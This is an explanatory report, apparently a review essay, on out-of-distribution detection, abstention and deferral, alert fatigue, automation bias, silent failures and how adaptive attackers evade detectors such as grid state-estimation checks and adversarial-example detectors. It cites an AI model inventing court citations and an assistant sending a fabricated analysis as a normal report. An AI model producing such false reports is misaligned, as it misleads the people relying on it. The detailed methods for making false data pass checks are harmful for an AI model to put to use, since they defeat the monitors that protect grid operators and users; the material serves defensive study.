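Applied to the 621 unsuitable and 4,752 suitable studies from Moscow, a detector with SCALE's far-input rates would catch about 590 of the unsuitable studies and wrongly hold back about 790 suitable ones. At SCALE's near-input rates, catching the same 590 would mean holding back about 2,840 suitable studies, or about 60% of them, and few clinics would keep using a detector that did that.

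More recent methods have mostly improved results on far inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on both images and text. On textures, its AUROC is 97% and its FPR95 is 18%, but on one of the near datasets its AUROC is 84% and its FPR95 is 61%. A method in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) greatly improves results on far inputs but consistently worsens them on the hardest near dataset. With the standard classifier, its AUROC on that dataset was 68.5%, compared with 72.1% for the maximum softmax probability.

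Sources disagree about which datasets count as "near" and which as "far". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists iNaturalist, a dataset of wildlife and plant photographs, as near to ImageNet, while most benchmarks count it as far. A claim about "near" inputs therefore means little without the name of the dataset.

No score is best for every model. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, the Mahalanobis distance improves from 55% to 79% on near inputs, while the energy score falls from 76% to 62%. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models with the same design and training images but different training methods. The type of unfamiliar input explained 34% of the variation in results, and the pairing of detector and model explained another 21%. Once models became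 more accurate than the standard one, detection got slightly worse on average. A team that retrains its model should therefore test its detector again, even if the new model is better at its main task.

In medical imaging, how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the detection method and the training data. Wollek and colleagues tested detection on X-rays of other body parts and got an average AUROC of 98% with the Mahalanobis distance, but only 72% with a version of the energy score. When they added such X-rays and ordinary photographs to the training data and trained the model to predict no disease for them, the AUROC rose to 99.9%. Adding a few thousand ordinary photographs without the X-rays gave 91%. A hospital that can list its likely input mistakes can therefore largely solve the problem by training on examples of them.

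A system can't recognise an input as unfamiliar when it shows a disease nobody has thought of. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, left four lung conditions out of the training data and tested whether detectors could flag them. None did significantly better than chance across all their trials. Newer methods do better on some near inputs, which resemble the training data more closely than far ones do. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a perfect AUROC on far medical images and an average of 90% on near ones, but results for individual near datasets ranged from 78% or lower to 99%.

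Some good scores may also come from detecting the wrong thing. The best of the 24 detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues tested used Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the model and averaged 96% on near inputs. On microscope images of tumours, it separated the unfamiliar ones almost perfectly when they came from a different species, scanner and institution. It did much worse when only the tumour type was different, so it was largely detecting new equipment rather than new biology.

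An alarm about new equipment can still be useful, because equipment may affect accuracy. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that a product's accuracy varied between hospitals, and listed different X-ray machines and image processing among the possible reasons. But an alarm about new equipment doesn't show that the system can recognise unknown diseases.

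### When detection can be learned

A detector usually learns from familiar examples alone, so it has to estimate where the familiar region ends. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that in several settings no method can learn to do this reliably. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because no detector can always be right about an image that could come from either group.

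*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection can be impossible even when the inputs a system was trained to handle never overlap with those it was not. Any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two groups, and some of these pass extremely close to the examples. A new input very close to a training example could therefore be on either side of the true boundary.

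The problem becomes solvable if every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close. It will wrongly flag some familiar inputs at first, but as training examples accumulate, the accepted zones will cover nearly all of the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

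This fits the benchmark results, since inputs far from the training data leave a wide gap and those near it leave a narrow gap or none. It gives developers no guarantee, because nobody knows how large the gap will be for future inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable without a gap if the groups do not overlap and the density of the data varies smoothly enough, but that is also hard to verify for photographs.

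### When a model should not answer

A model can also be unsure about a familiar input, such as a chest X-ray with a faint shadow. It can then abstain and pass the case to a person. Chow's rule, from papers published in 1957 and 1970, determines when this is worthwhile.

Suppose a review by a person costs $20 and an error costs $500. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected cost of using it is (1 − p) × $500. The model should answer if this is no more than $20, so

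(1 − p) × 500 ≤ 20, or p ≥ 1 − 20/500 = 0.96

The model should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $500, c is 0.04 and the threshold is 96%. At 97% confidence, the expected cost of an error is $15, so the model should answer. At 90%, it is $50, so a review is cheaper.

The rule depends only on whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, not on its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review that costs 0.2 times as much as an error, where the model answers at any confidence above 80%. If a review costs more than half as much as an error and there are only two possible answers, the model should never abstain, because its confidence in the more likely answer is always at least 50%.

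A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, the model should be right in about 97% of the cases to which it assigns 97% confidence. Suppose an overconfident model assigns 97% to 1,000 cases but gets only 900 right. Chow's rule lets it answer all of them, and the 100 errors cost $50,000, whereas reviewing every case would have cost $20,000. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

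Developers can improve calibration by comparing the model's confidence with its results on held-out cases. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant, chosen to make the confidence match the results. But this calibrates the model for inputs like the held-out cases. In the ImageNet tests, rescaling the probabilities raised the AUROC on near inputs only from 76% to 77%. The surgical model's confidence averaged 94% on strange "graspers", so it would probably have exceeded a 96% threshold on many of them. It is therefore safer to check whether an input is familiar before applying Chow's rule to the model's confidence.

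### Comparing the model with the person

The calculation above also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is perfect. Learning to defer drops this assumption. The system estimates, for each case, how likely the person is to be right as well as the model, and defers if

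p(person is right) − p(model is right) > c

With the same costs, a case should go to a person only if the person's chance of being right is more than 4 percentage points higher than the model's. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a blurred image and a radiologist has a 72% chance. Chow's rule would send the image for review because 70% is far below the 96% threshold. But the review costs $20 and adds only 2 points, worth $10 in avoided errors. Unless a better image or a better expert is available, the model should answer.

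*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) also moves beyond a constant penalty for review because it ignores the quality of the expert. Accounting for that quality requires records of how people did on similar cases, and their performance may change once they receive mostly hard ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a method for adding deferral to a model that is already trained.

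### Tests on road signs and mammograms

*Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a runtime monitor, a program that checks inputs while a model is in use. The researchers tested it on models that recognise traffic signs, using invalid inputs that were pictures of commercial logos, which a car's camera might well see by the road. The monitor contains small networks that learn to compress and reconstruct the model's internal values for valid signs. It flags a new image if a network's reconstruction error is more than two to four times the average.

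The monitor caught 95% of the logos with one model and 93% with another. It also wrongly flagged 10% and 8% of the genuine traffic signs, respectively. A car that handed control to its driver at every flag would do so needlessly 80 to 100 times per 1,000 genuine signs. A car could use a milder response, such as waiting for the next video frame, but only if it had time.

In one approach to breast-cancer screening, the model answers only when it is confident that a scan is clear, and radiologists read the rest. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* compares this arrangement with radiologists' actual decisions. The AI would have cleared 85,220 exams, including 223 from women with cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, so the AI would have added 141 misses, or about one in 600 cleared exams. The exams left for radiologists included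 66 cancers that they had originally missed. If having fewer exams to read helped them catch between 10% and 70% of these, the net number of additional misses would fall to between 134 and 95.

By Chow's reasoning, whether an error rate of one in 600 is acceptable depends on how the cost of an error compares with the cost of a review. If reading an exam cost $20, having the AI clear 85,220 exams would save about $1.7 million, or between $12,000 and $18,000 for each additional missed cancer. The arrangement would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer cost less than that. If it costs more, the AI should leave more of the doubtful exams to radiologists.

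## Do operators act on the warnings they get?

An alarm about bad data helps only if people act on it. Sending doubtful mammograms to radiologists, for example, helps only if the radiologists read them carefully. Engineers at Google fixed most of the anomalies that their data checks reported. In hospitals, by contrast, clinicians may dismiss more than 90% of drug alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Whether people act seems to depend largely on how often earlier alarms were right and whether the message gives them anything to do.

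### What a useful warning contains

An operator can learn from a useful warning which input failed, which expectation it broke, the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, and what to do next. Many real warnings leave out nearly all of this. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built on language models, that sends its owner a digest every evening. The digest failed two evenings in a row, and the owner got only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a standard code for a bad reply from another server. The system had stopped calling its main AI provider after repeated errors, and daytime jobs had already used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider's reply contained the reason, but it passed through three programs on its way to the owner, and each dropped part of it. An operator who sees only "502" can try again, but wouldn't know to buy more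 quota or move some jobs.

Google Cloud documents much more informative errors for its anti-money-laundering AI, which looks for suspicious customers in a bank's data. The software checks the bank's tables when the bank creates a dataset, and again before tuning, training, testing or running a model. Each error includes a fixed code for the type of problem, the number of occurrences, the table, the field, a description, and a line of pseudo-code for the test that failed. The comparison below uses the example of transactions that refer to accounts missing from AccountPartyLink, the table that connects accounts to customers. The count and the last column are invented.

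| Part of the warning | Vague message | Google's error | What the bank could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that failed | "Invalid data" | Transaction table, account_id field, 4,200 occurrences | |
| Broken expectation | | every account_id must exist in AccountPartyLink | |
| Likely cause | | | last night's export of accounts stopped early |
| Consequence | | | the model cannot connect these payments to customers |
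| Next step | | | rerun the export and create the dataset again |

The count gives a clue to the cause. A dozen missing accounts might belong to new customers whom a branch registered late, but if every account is missing, somebody has probably loaded the wrong file. A program can use the fixed code to send each type of error to the team that can correct it. Unlike the description in the table, some of Google's descriptions also include a consequence or a next step. If every customer in the data has left the bank over money laundering, or none has, the description includes the warning that "useful AML model labels cannot be created". Another refers the reader to the documentation for the correct data types.

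The likely cause is usually the hardest part of a warning to supply, because the evidence is in another team's system. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. One team had spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the program that brings in source data. A participant said the company records such changes but doesn't automatically link them to alarms. Without that link, people have to guess the cause, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they first suspected an attack.

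A complete message is useless if the person who receives it can't act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists examples from hospitals. One alert is meant to prompt nurses to request a suicide assessment, but nurses cannot make the request from the alert. It also relies on diagnoses from the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission. Another alert appears when a physician opens a patient's list of home medications before the pharmacist has finished with it.

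### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are bad. It has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds good. It catches 95 of the bad inputs, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable ones, which is 9,999. Precision is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operators will spend about 840 hours on them, or almost nine hours for each bad input they find.

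Better recall would barely help. A detector that caught all 100 bad inputs would still have a precision of only 0.99%. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector can raise only as many false alarms as true ones:

95 / 999,900 ≈ 0.0095%

That is about one false alarm per 10,500 acceptable inputs, a rate 105 times lower than before. The table gives the rate for other targets, with recall still at 95%.

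| Share of alarms that are right | False alarms allowed | False-positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 0.086% |
| 50% | 95 | 0.0095% |
| 90% | about 11 | 0.0011% |

Judging a detector by its error rates alone, without accounting for how rare bad inputs are, is the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formally showing its consequences for security alerts, and describes it as still a main cause of alarm fatigue two decades later. A 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), found that the teams that watch company networks for attacks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false.

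Few detectors can reach a false-positive rate of one in 10,500. An alternative is to rank the alerts so that people start with the most suspicious and continue until they run out of time. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking that combines five clues. An alert ranks higher if its rule has a high severity, if the same machine has many other alerts around the same time, if those alerts are of different types, if its type is rare, and if it does not recur at regular intervals. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day could mean someone has broken in and is copying data.

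Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had an average AUROC of 92%, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. With 9,999 false alarms, an average true alarm would then have about 800 false ones ahead of it instead of 2,800, a large reduction but still a long queue. No analysts took part, so the study didn't test whether a better ranking changes how they respond, and four of the five networks that supplied the data were test networks. Companies that use such rankings have reported gains, including one where the share of alerts that were correct rose from 7% to 33%, but Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotal.

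### How Meta replaced the alerts its engineers had silenced

Meta retrains many of its models on each new day's data, so a day of bad data can replace a good model with a broken one. But a check that blocks retraining too often leaves an outdated model in use. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's first attempt at alerts for bad data failed. The system alerted an on-call engineer whenever the share of records with a value for some feature fell by more than 30%. False alarms were so frequent that engineers silenced the alerts. Some spent months adjusting the threshold, which improved precision, but the best setting differed from one dataset to the next, and they eventually abandoned the method.

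In a system with tens of thousands of features, something is nearly always broken, but most faults don't matter because a model can lose an unimportant feature without becoming less accurate. One fault can also trigger several alarms when features are closely related. For example, separate features may record whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds and five seconds. Using a single threshold for all features adds false alarms and misses real faults. If a feature normally has values in 90% of records on weekdays and 50% on Saturdays, it will raise an alarm every week. If another is always about 95% complete, within one percentage point, a drop to 80% almost certainly means something has gone wrong, but the same threshold won't raise an alarm.

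Meta's replacement, GATE, works in four steps:

1. It groups features that tend to change together, using about a month of past data.
2. For each feature it computes six daily statistics, such as the share of missing values, the average, and the number of different values. It expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the average of the past week. The steady feature that drops to 80% would score 15.
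3. It averages these scores within each group, which reduces the day to six numbers per group.
4. It compares these numbers with those of the most similar normal days in the past, and raises an alarm if the average distance is too large. An ordinary Saturday will resemble earlier Saturdays, so it should pass.

The averaging removes many false alarms, but it can also hide a fault. If one feature in a group of 100 scores 15 and the rest score 1, the group's average is only 1.14. Missing the fault is often harmless when the features are similar, because the model still has the other 99.

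The test used two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 features, from models that predict whether someone will click on a recommendation. Shankar and colleagues counted a day as a failure if the model's error rose, its probabilities became inaccurate or clicks fell beyond a set limit. They used three severity levels, each with higher limits, and at each level they set every method's threshold to catch 90% of the failures and compared precision. GATE had the highest precision at every level in both datasets, although another method tied with it twice. It was 2.9 times as precise as an earlier nearest-neighbour method on one dataset and 1.3 times as precise on the other, which gives the average of 2.1. That average compares GATE with the nearest-neighbour method, not with the missing-value alerts that engineers had silenced. The test did include a refined version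 of those alerts, and on the first dataset GATE was about twice as precise as every other method at two of the three severity levels.

A month is a short test of GATE. At the highest severity level, only 17% of the days in the first dataset, about five days, were failures. In the second dataset, around half the days were failures, far more than in most of Meta's pipelines, and such a high share makes it easy for any method to be precise. GATE also needs about a week of history before its alarms are meaningful.

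Shankar and colleagues report that GATE reduced alarm fatigue among the engineers on call, and describe one case where it helped them find out why a model's performance had dropped. After several days nobody knew the cause, because most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic. GATE ranked one group of features highest, and many of their names had to do with audio, so the engineers could see at once that the bug involved sound.

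One team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups had arrived at a similar idea. It treats a shift in the data as important only if several signals move together, such as a rise in missing values and a change in the model's predictions. Few monitoring methods have been tested even as much as GATE. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and only nine tested the monitoring on a live system.

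### What clinicians do with alerts

The best records of how people respond to warnings come from hospitals, whose software logs each alert and what the clinician did next. Many of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact badly. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts in different health systems, with a median of 87%. One medical centre's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new alerts more readily.

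A high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. But in 650 of those cases, they gave as their reason that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have selected a reason just to close the window, and the selection doesn't show whether they followed through. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue, since an override can be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message.

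Clinicians do act on alerts that contain new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The acceptance rate was 96% for patients who had not taken such painkillers before, compared with 40% for those who had. This is probably because a doctor whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble has evidence against the warning. Taking the patient's history into account could eliminate many of the alerts that doctors now dismiss.

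The number of alerts seems to matter too. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, UK nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier wards might explain some of the difference.

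AI models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have the same problem. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in an independent test, a widely used model from the software company Epic had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%, meaning it missed two in three patients with sepsis and raised about seven false alarms for every correct one.

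Hospitals often let staff mute such alerts for a while, which can suppress later alerts for the patients the model is meant to protect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a newer version of Epic's model in one regional health system. When the researchers simulated muting, the AUROC fell to 53%, little better than guessing. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early in their stay. If a nurse mutes the alert then, the useful alarm hours later never appears.

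Despite these override rates, sepsis alerts may save lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 emergency patients, in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. For another model, TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it. That comparison wasn't randomised, so the difference may partly reflect clinicians responding fastest to the patients they could help most.

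### Trusting the machine over the evidence

Alarm fatigue leads people to dismiss correct warnings. People also accept wrong answers because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. This bias matters for any system that passes doubtful cases to a person, because the reviewer often sees the model's answer first.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might lose its users' trust.

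Training does not remove the effect. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

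Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so it compares good advice with bad but does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it is, because wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy below what they achieved without AI. The same review reports that showing people the AI's reasons does not consistently help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

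A well-designed warning can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians saw both the benchmark accuracy and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light could also mislead if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. But it differed from case to case, unlike a standard disclaimer, so physicians could use it to decide which cases to check more closely.

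### Failures that raise no alarm

Operators can also too readily take the absence of warnings as evidence that the system works. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. In one of these, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, because faults such as a server running out of memory produce errors at once.

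The 53% is a rough figure. Failures that reach the courts or the press are unusually severe, and Bajaj alone judged which were silent. A second person checked 20 cases, but only for the type of failure. Five of the 19 silent cases are faults in the evaluation itself, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon software, an accounting system from 1999 that is not AI in the usual sense.

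Wu's study of the personal assistant shows how such failures happen. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a faulty character in a web page cut a request short, causing it to fail. A program then saved the error messages in a file meant for summaries of the owner's notes. The language model, which was supposed to find themes in the file, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a normal report. Even a basic format check on the file could have caught the error messages before the model read them.

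The longest failure, a backup that did not work for 60 days, was hard to diagnose because the operating system had also denied the diagnostic tools access. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A check that cannot run should report that it could not run, because an operator will otherwise assume that nothing is wrong.

A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures, while the automated tests caught almost none. The tests' share is low partly because the study counted only silent failures, which excludes any that a test caught at once. The study also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet. It covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu classified the failures together with Claude, the AI model that had helped build the system. But the focus groups of Leest and colleagues also suggest that teams rely on people to notice failures.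 "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant said. A participant in the same group described a filter that had removed a quarter of the team's data for a few months before anyone noticed.

Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, and tests each new check by creating the fault it should catch. One of these tests raised no alarm, and the investigation found 67 older checks that had been running empty code and passing for months.

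## Why do checks that catch accidents miss deliberate manipulation?

Creating faults on purpose, as Wu does, is a good way to test how well a check catches accidental ones. An attacker can use the same kind of test to get past the check, by trying many bad inputs until one raises no alarm.

### Random faults and deliberate searches

Suppose a check catches 99% of bad inputs. If a faulty program produces 100 different bad inputs, one will get through on average. An attacker who tries 100 different bad inputs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and a 99% chance after 460 attempts.

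An attacker who knows a check's rule may not need to experiment to get past it. If a bank reviews every transfer of $10,000 or more, a fraudster can avoid review by sending $9,900. The share of bad inputs that pass is what matters for accidents, but for attacks it matters more whether any harmful input passes and how hard it is to find.

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Many tests of detectors leave such attackers out and measure only the share of known attacks the detector catches. Those attacks weren't designed to evade that detector, so the result overstates how well it will work against attacks that are. Evtimov and colleagues make the same criticism of security benchmarks, which hold the attacker's abilities fixed. Defences with high scores have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

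### Sensors that agree on a false reading

In electricity grids, it is possible to calculate exactly which false data will pass a check. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from more meters than it strictly needs, so if one meter breaks, its reading will usually disagree with what the others imply. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how an attacker who controls the right meters can make false readings agree with one another.

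Suppose, for example, that three sensors measure the same temperature and read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9. The best estimate is their average, 10.0, and the readings differ from it by 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The residual combines these differences into one number, √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If each sensor is typically off by about 0.1, a limit of 0.24 on the residual gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

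| Change | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.14 | no |
| Add 5 to one sensor | 15.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.7 | 4.08 | yes |
| Add 5 to two sensors | 15.0, 15.1, 9.9 | 13.3 | 4.21 | yes |
| Add 5 to all three | 15.0, 15.1, 14.9 | 15.0 | 0.14 | no |

One broken sensor triggers the alarm. Three sensors that broke independently would almost never be wrong by the same amount, so they would trigger it too. But an attacker who controls all three can add 5 to each, which moves the estimate from 10 to 15 and leaves the residual unchanged, so the alarm doesn't go off.

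The same reasoning works for a grid with m meters and n unknown quantities. Engineers describe the readings z as

z = Hx + e

where x is the true state, e is the meters' errors, and H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read in any state. For the three sensors, x is the temperature and H is a column of three ones. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a limit τ.

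An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds a = Hc to the readings. These are the changes the meters would have shown if the state really had shifted by c, so the best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

‖(z + a) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖(z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

If the genuine readings pass, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Lowering the limit τ does not help, because any value that rejects the false readings also rejects the genuine ones.

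The condition a = Hc also shows why it helps to have a sensor that the attacker can't reach. To stay hidden, the attacker has to add the same amount to all three temperature sensors, so if one is out of reach, no hidden attack is possible. A grid needs more protected meters than that. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The protected meters need to determine the whole state alone, because any false state would then contradict at least one of them. *Protection Against False Data Injection Attacks Considering Degrees of Freedom* reports that securing even a small set of meters greatly reduces the attacker's freedom.

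An attacker who controls two of the three sensors will trigger the alarm, but may benefit from a common response to it, which is to discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate. In the third row of the table, that reading comes from the sensor the attacker doesn't control, and is 3.4 away from the estimate. Discarding it leaves only the attacker's two sensors, which agree on about 15. Engineers already knew that related errors could make a good meter look like the worst one, and had developed better ways to identify bad readings. But according to Liu and colleagues, those methods still relied on the residual to detect that anything was wrong.

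An attacker who controls only one sensor can add about 0.24 before the alarm goes off, which moves the average by 0.08. The check limits the damage to less than a sensor's ordinary error, though it does not stop the attacker.

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which has 1,122 meters. An attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out a hidden attack. That is all three of the temperature sensors, or about three-quarters of the meters in the largest grid. With 30% of the meters chosen at random, a hidden attack was possible about 60% of the time. An attacker who chooses the meters carefully needs far fewer. Four were enough to introduce some error, and putting a chosen error into a chosen quantity took ten in most cases.

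Such attacks are hard to carry out. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The calculations also use a simplified model that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced staff might notice something wrong. The simulations therefore show that the check has a weakness, but they don't show that such attacks are common.

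CrossCheck, which compares traffic counters across a network, also relies on errors being independent, and an attacker who controlled many routers could coordinate them.

### Detectors for altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers found it hard to build classifiers that resist such changes, so many tried instead to detect and reject the altered images.

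In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used handwritten digits and small colour photographs to test ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how the developers trained it but has no copy, and one who knows everything about it. The table shows how three of the detectors did.

| Detector | Older, weaker attacks | Stronger attack, attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
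|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for altered images (digits) | nearly all caught | 98.5% caught | none caught |
| Second network that examines the classifier's inner layers (photographs) | 99% caught | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | evaded completely |
| Test of whether random changes to the classifier alter its answer (digits) | 96% caught | 75% caught | 2% caught |

Attackers who knew how a detector worked defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. To evade one of the detectors, attackers had to make changes about 10% larger on average than they would without it. Partial knowledge was nearly as useful. An attacker who trained a similar detector on different data and practised against it succeeded 98% of the time.

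One detector of altered images worked on pictures of digits because of an accident in how the pictures had been prepared. The pixels near the edges were almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. Photographs had no such border, and the detector could not distinguish altered photographs from natural ones. Even on the digits, an attacker could evade it by leaving the edges unchanged. Similarly, some medical detectors that seemed to recognise new diseases were mostly recognising new equipment.

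The third detector in the table was the hardest to beat. It caught 60% of the altered images in the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They then redesigned the attack, and 98% got through. A researcher who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the defence partly worked. On photographs, evading this detector required changes about five times as large as usual, but people still couldn't see them.

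These detectors are old, and their exact scores no longer matter much. The advice on testing is still useful: evaluators should use the strongest known attacks, then design new ones for the specific defence, and report false positives along with the share of attacks caught.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved a general result about detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an image. Let ε be the largest change the attacker can make, measured as a distance between images. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within that distance.

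The theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

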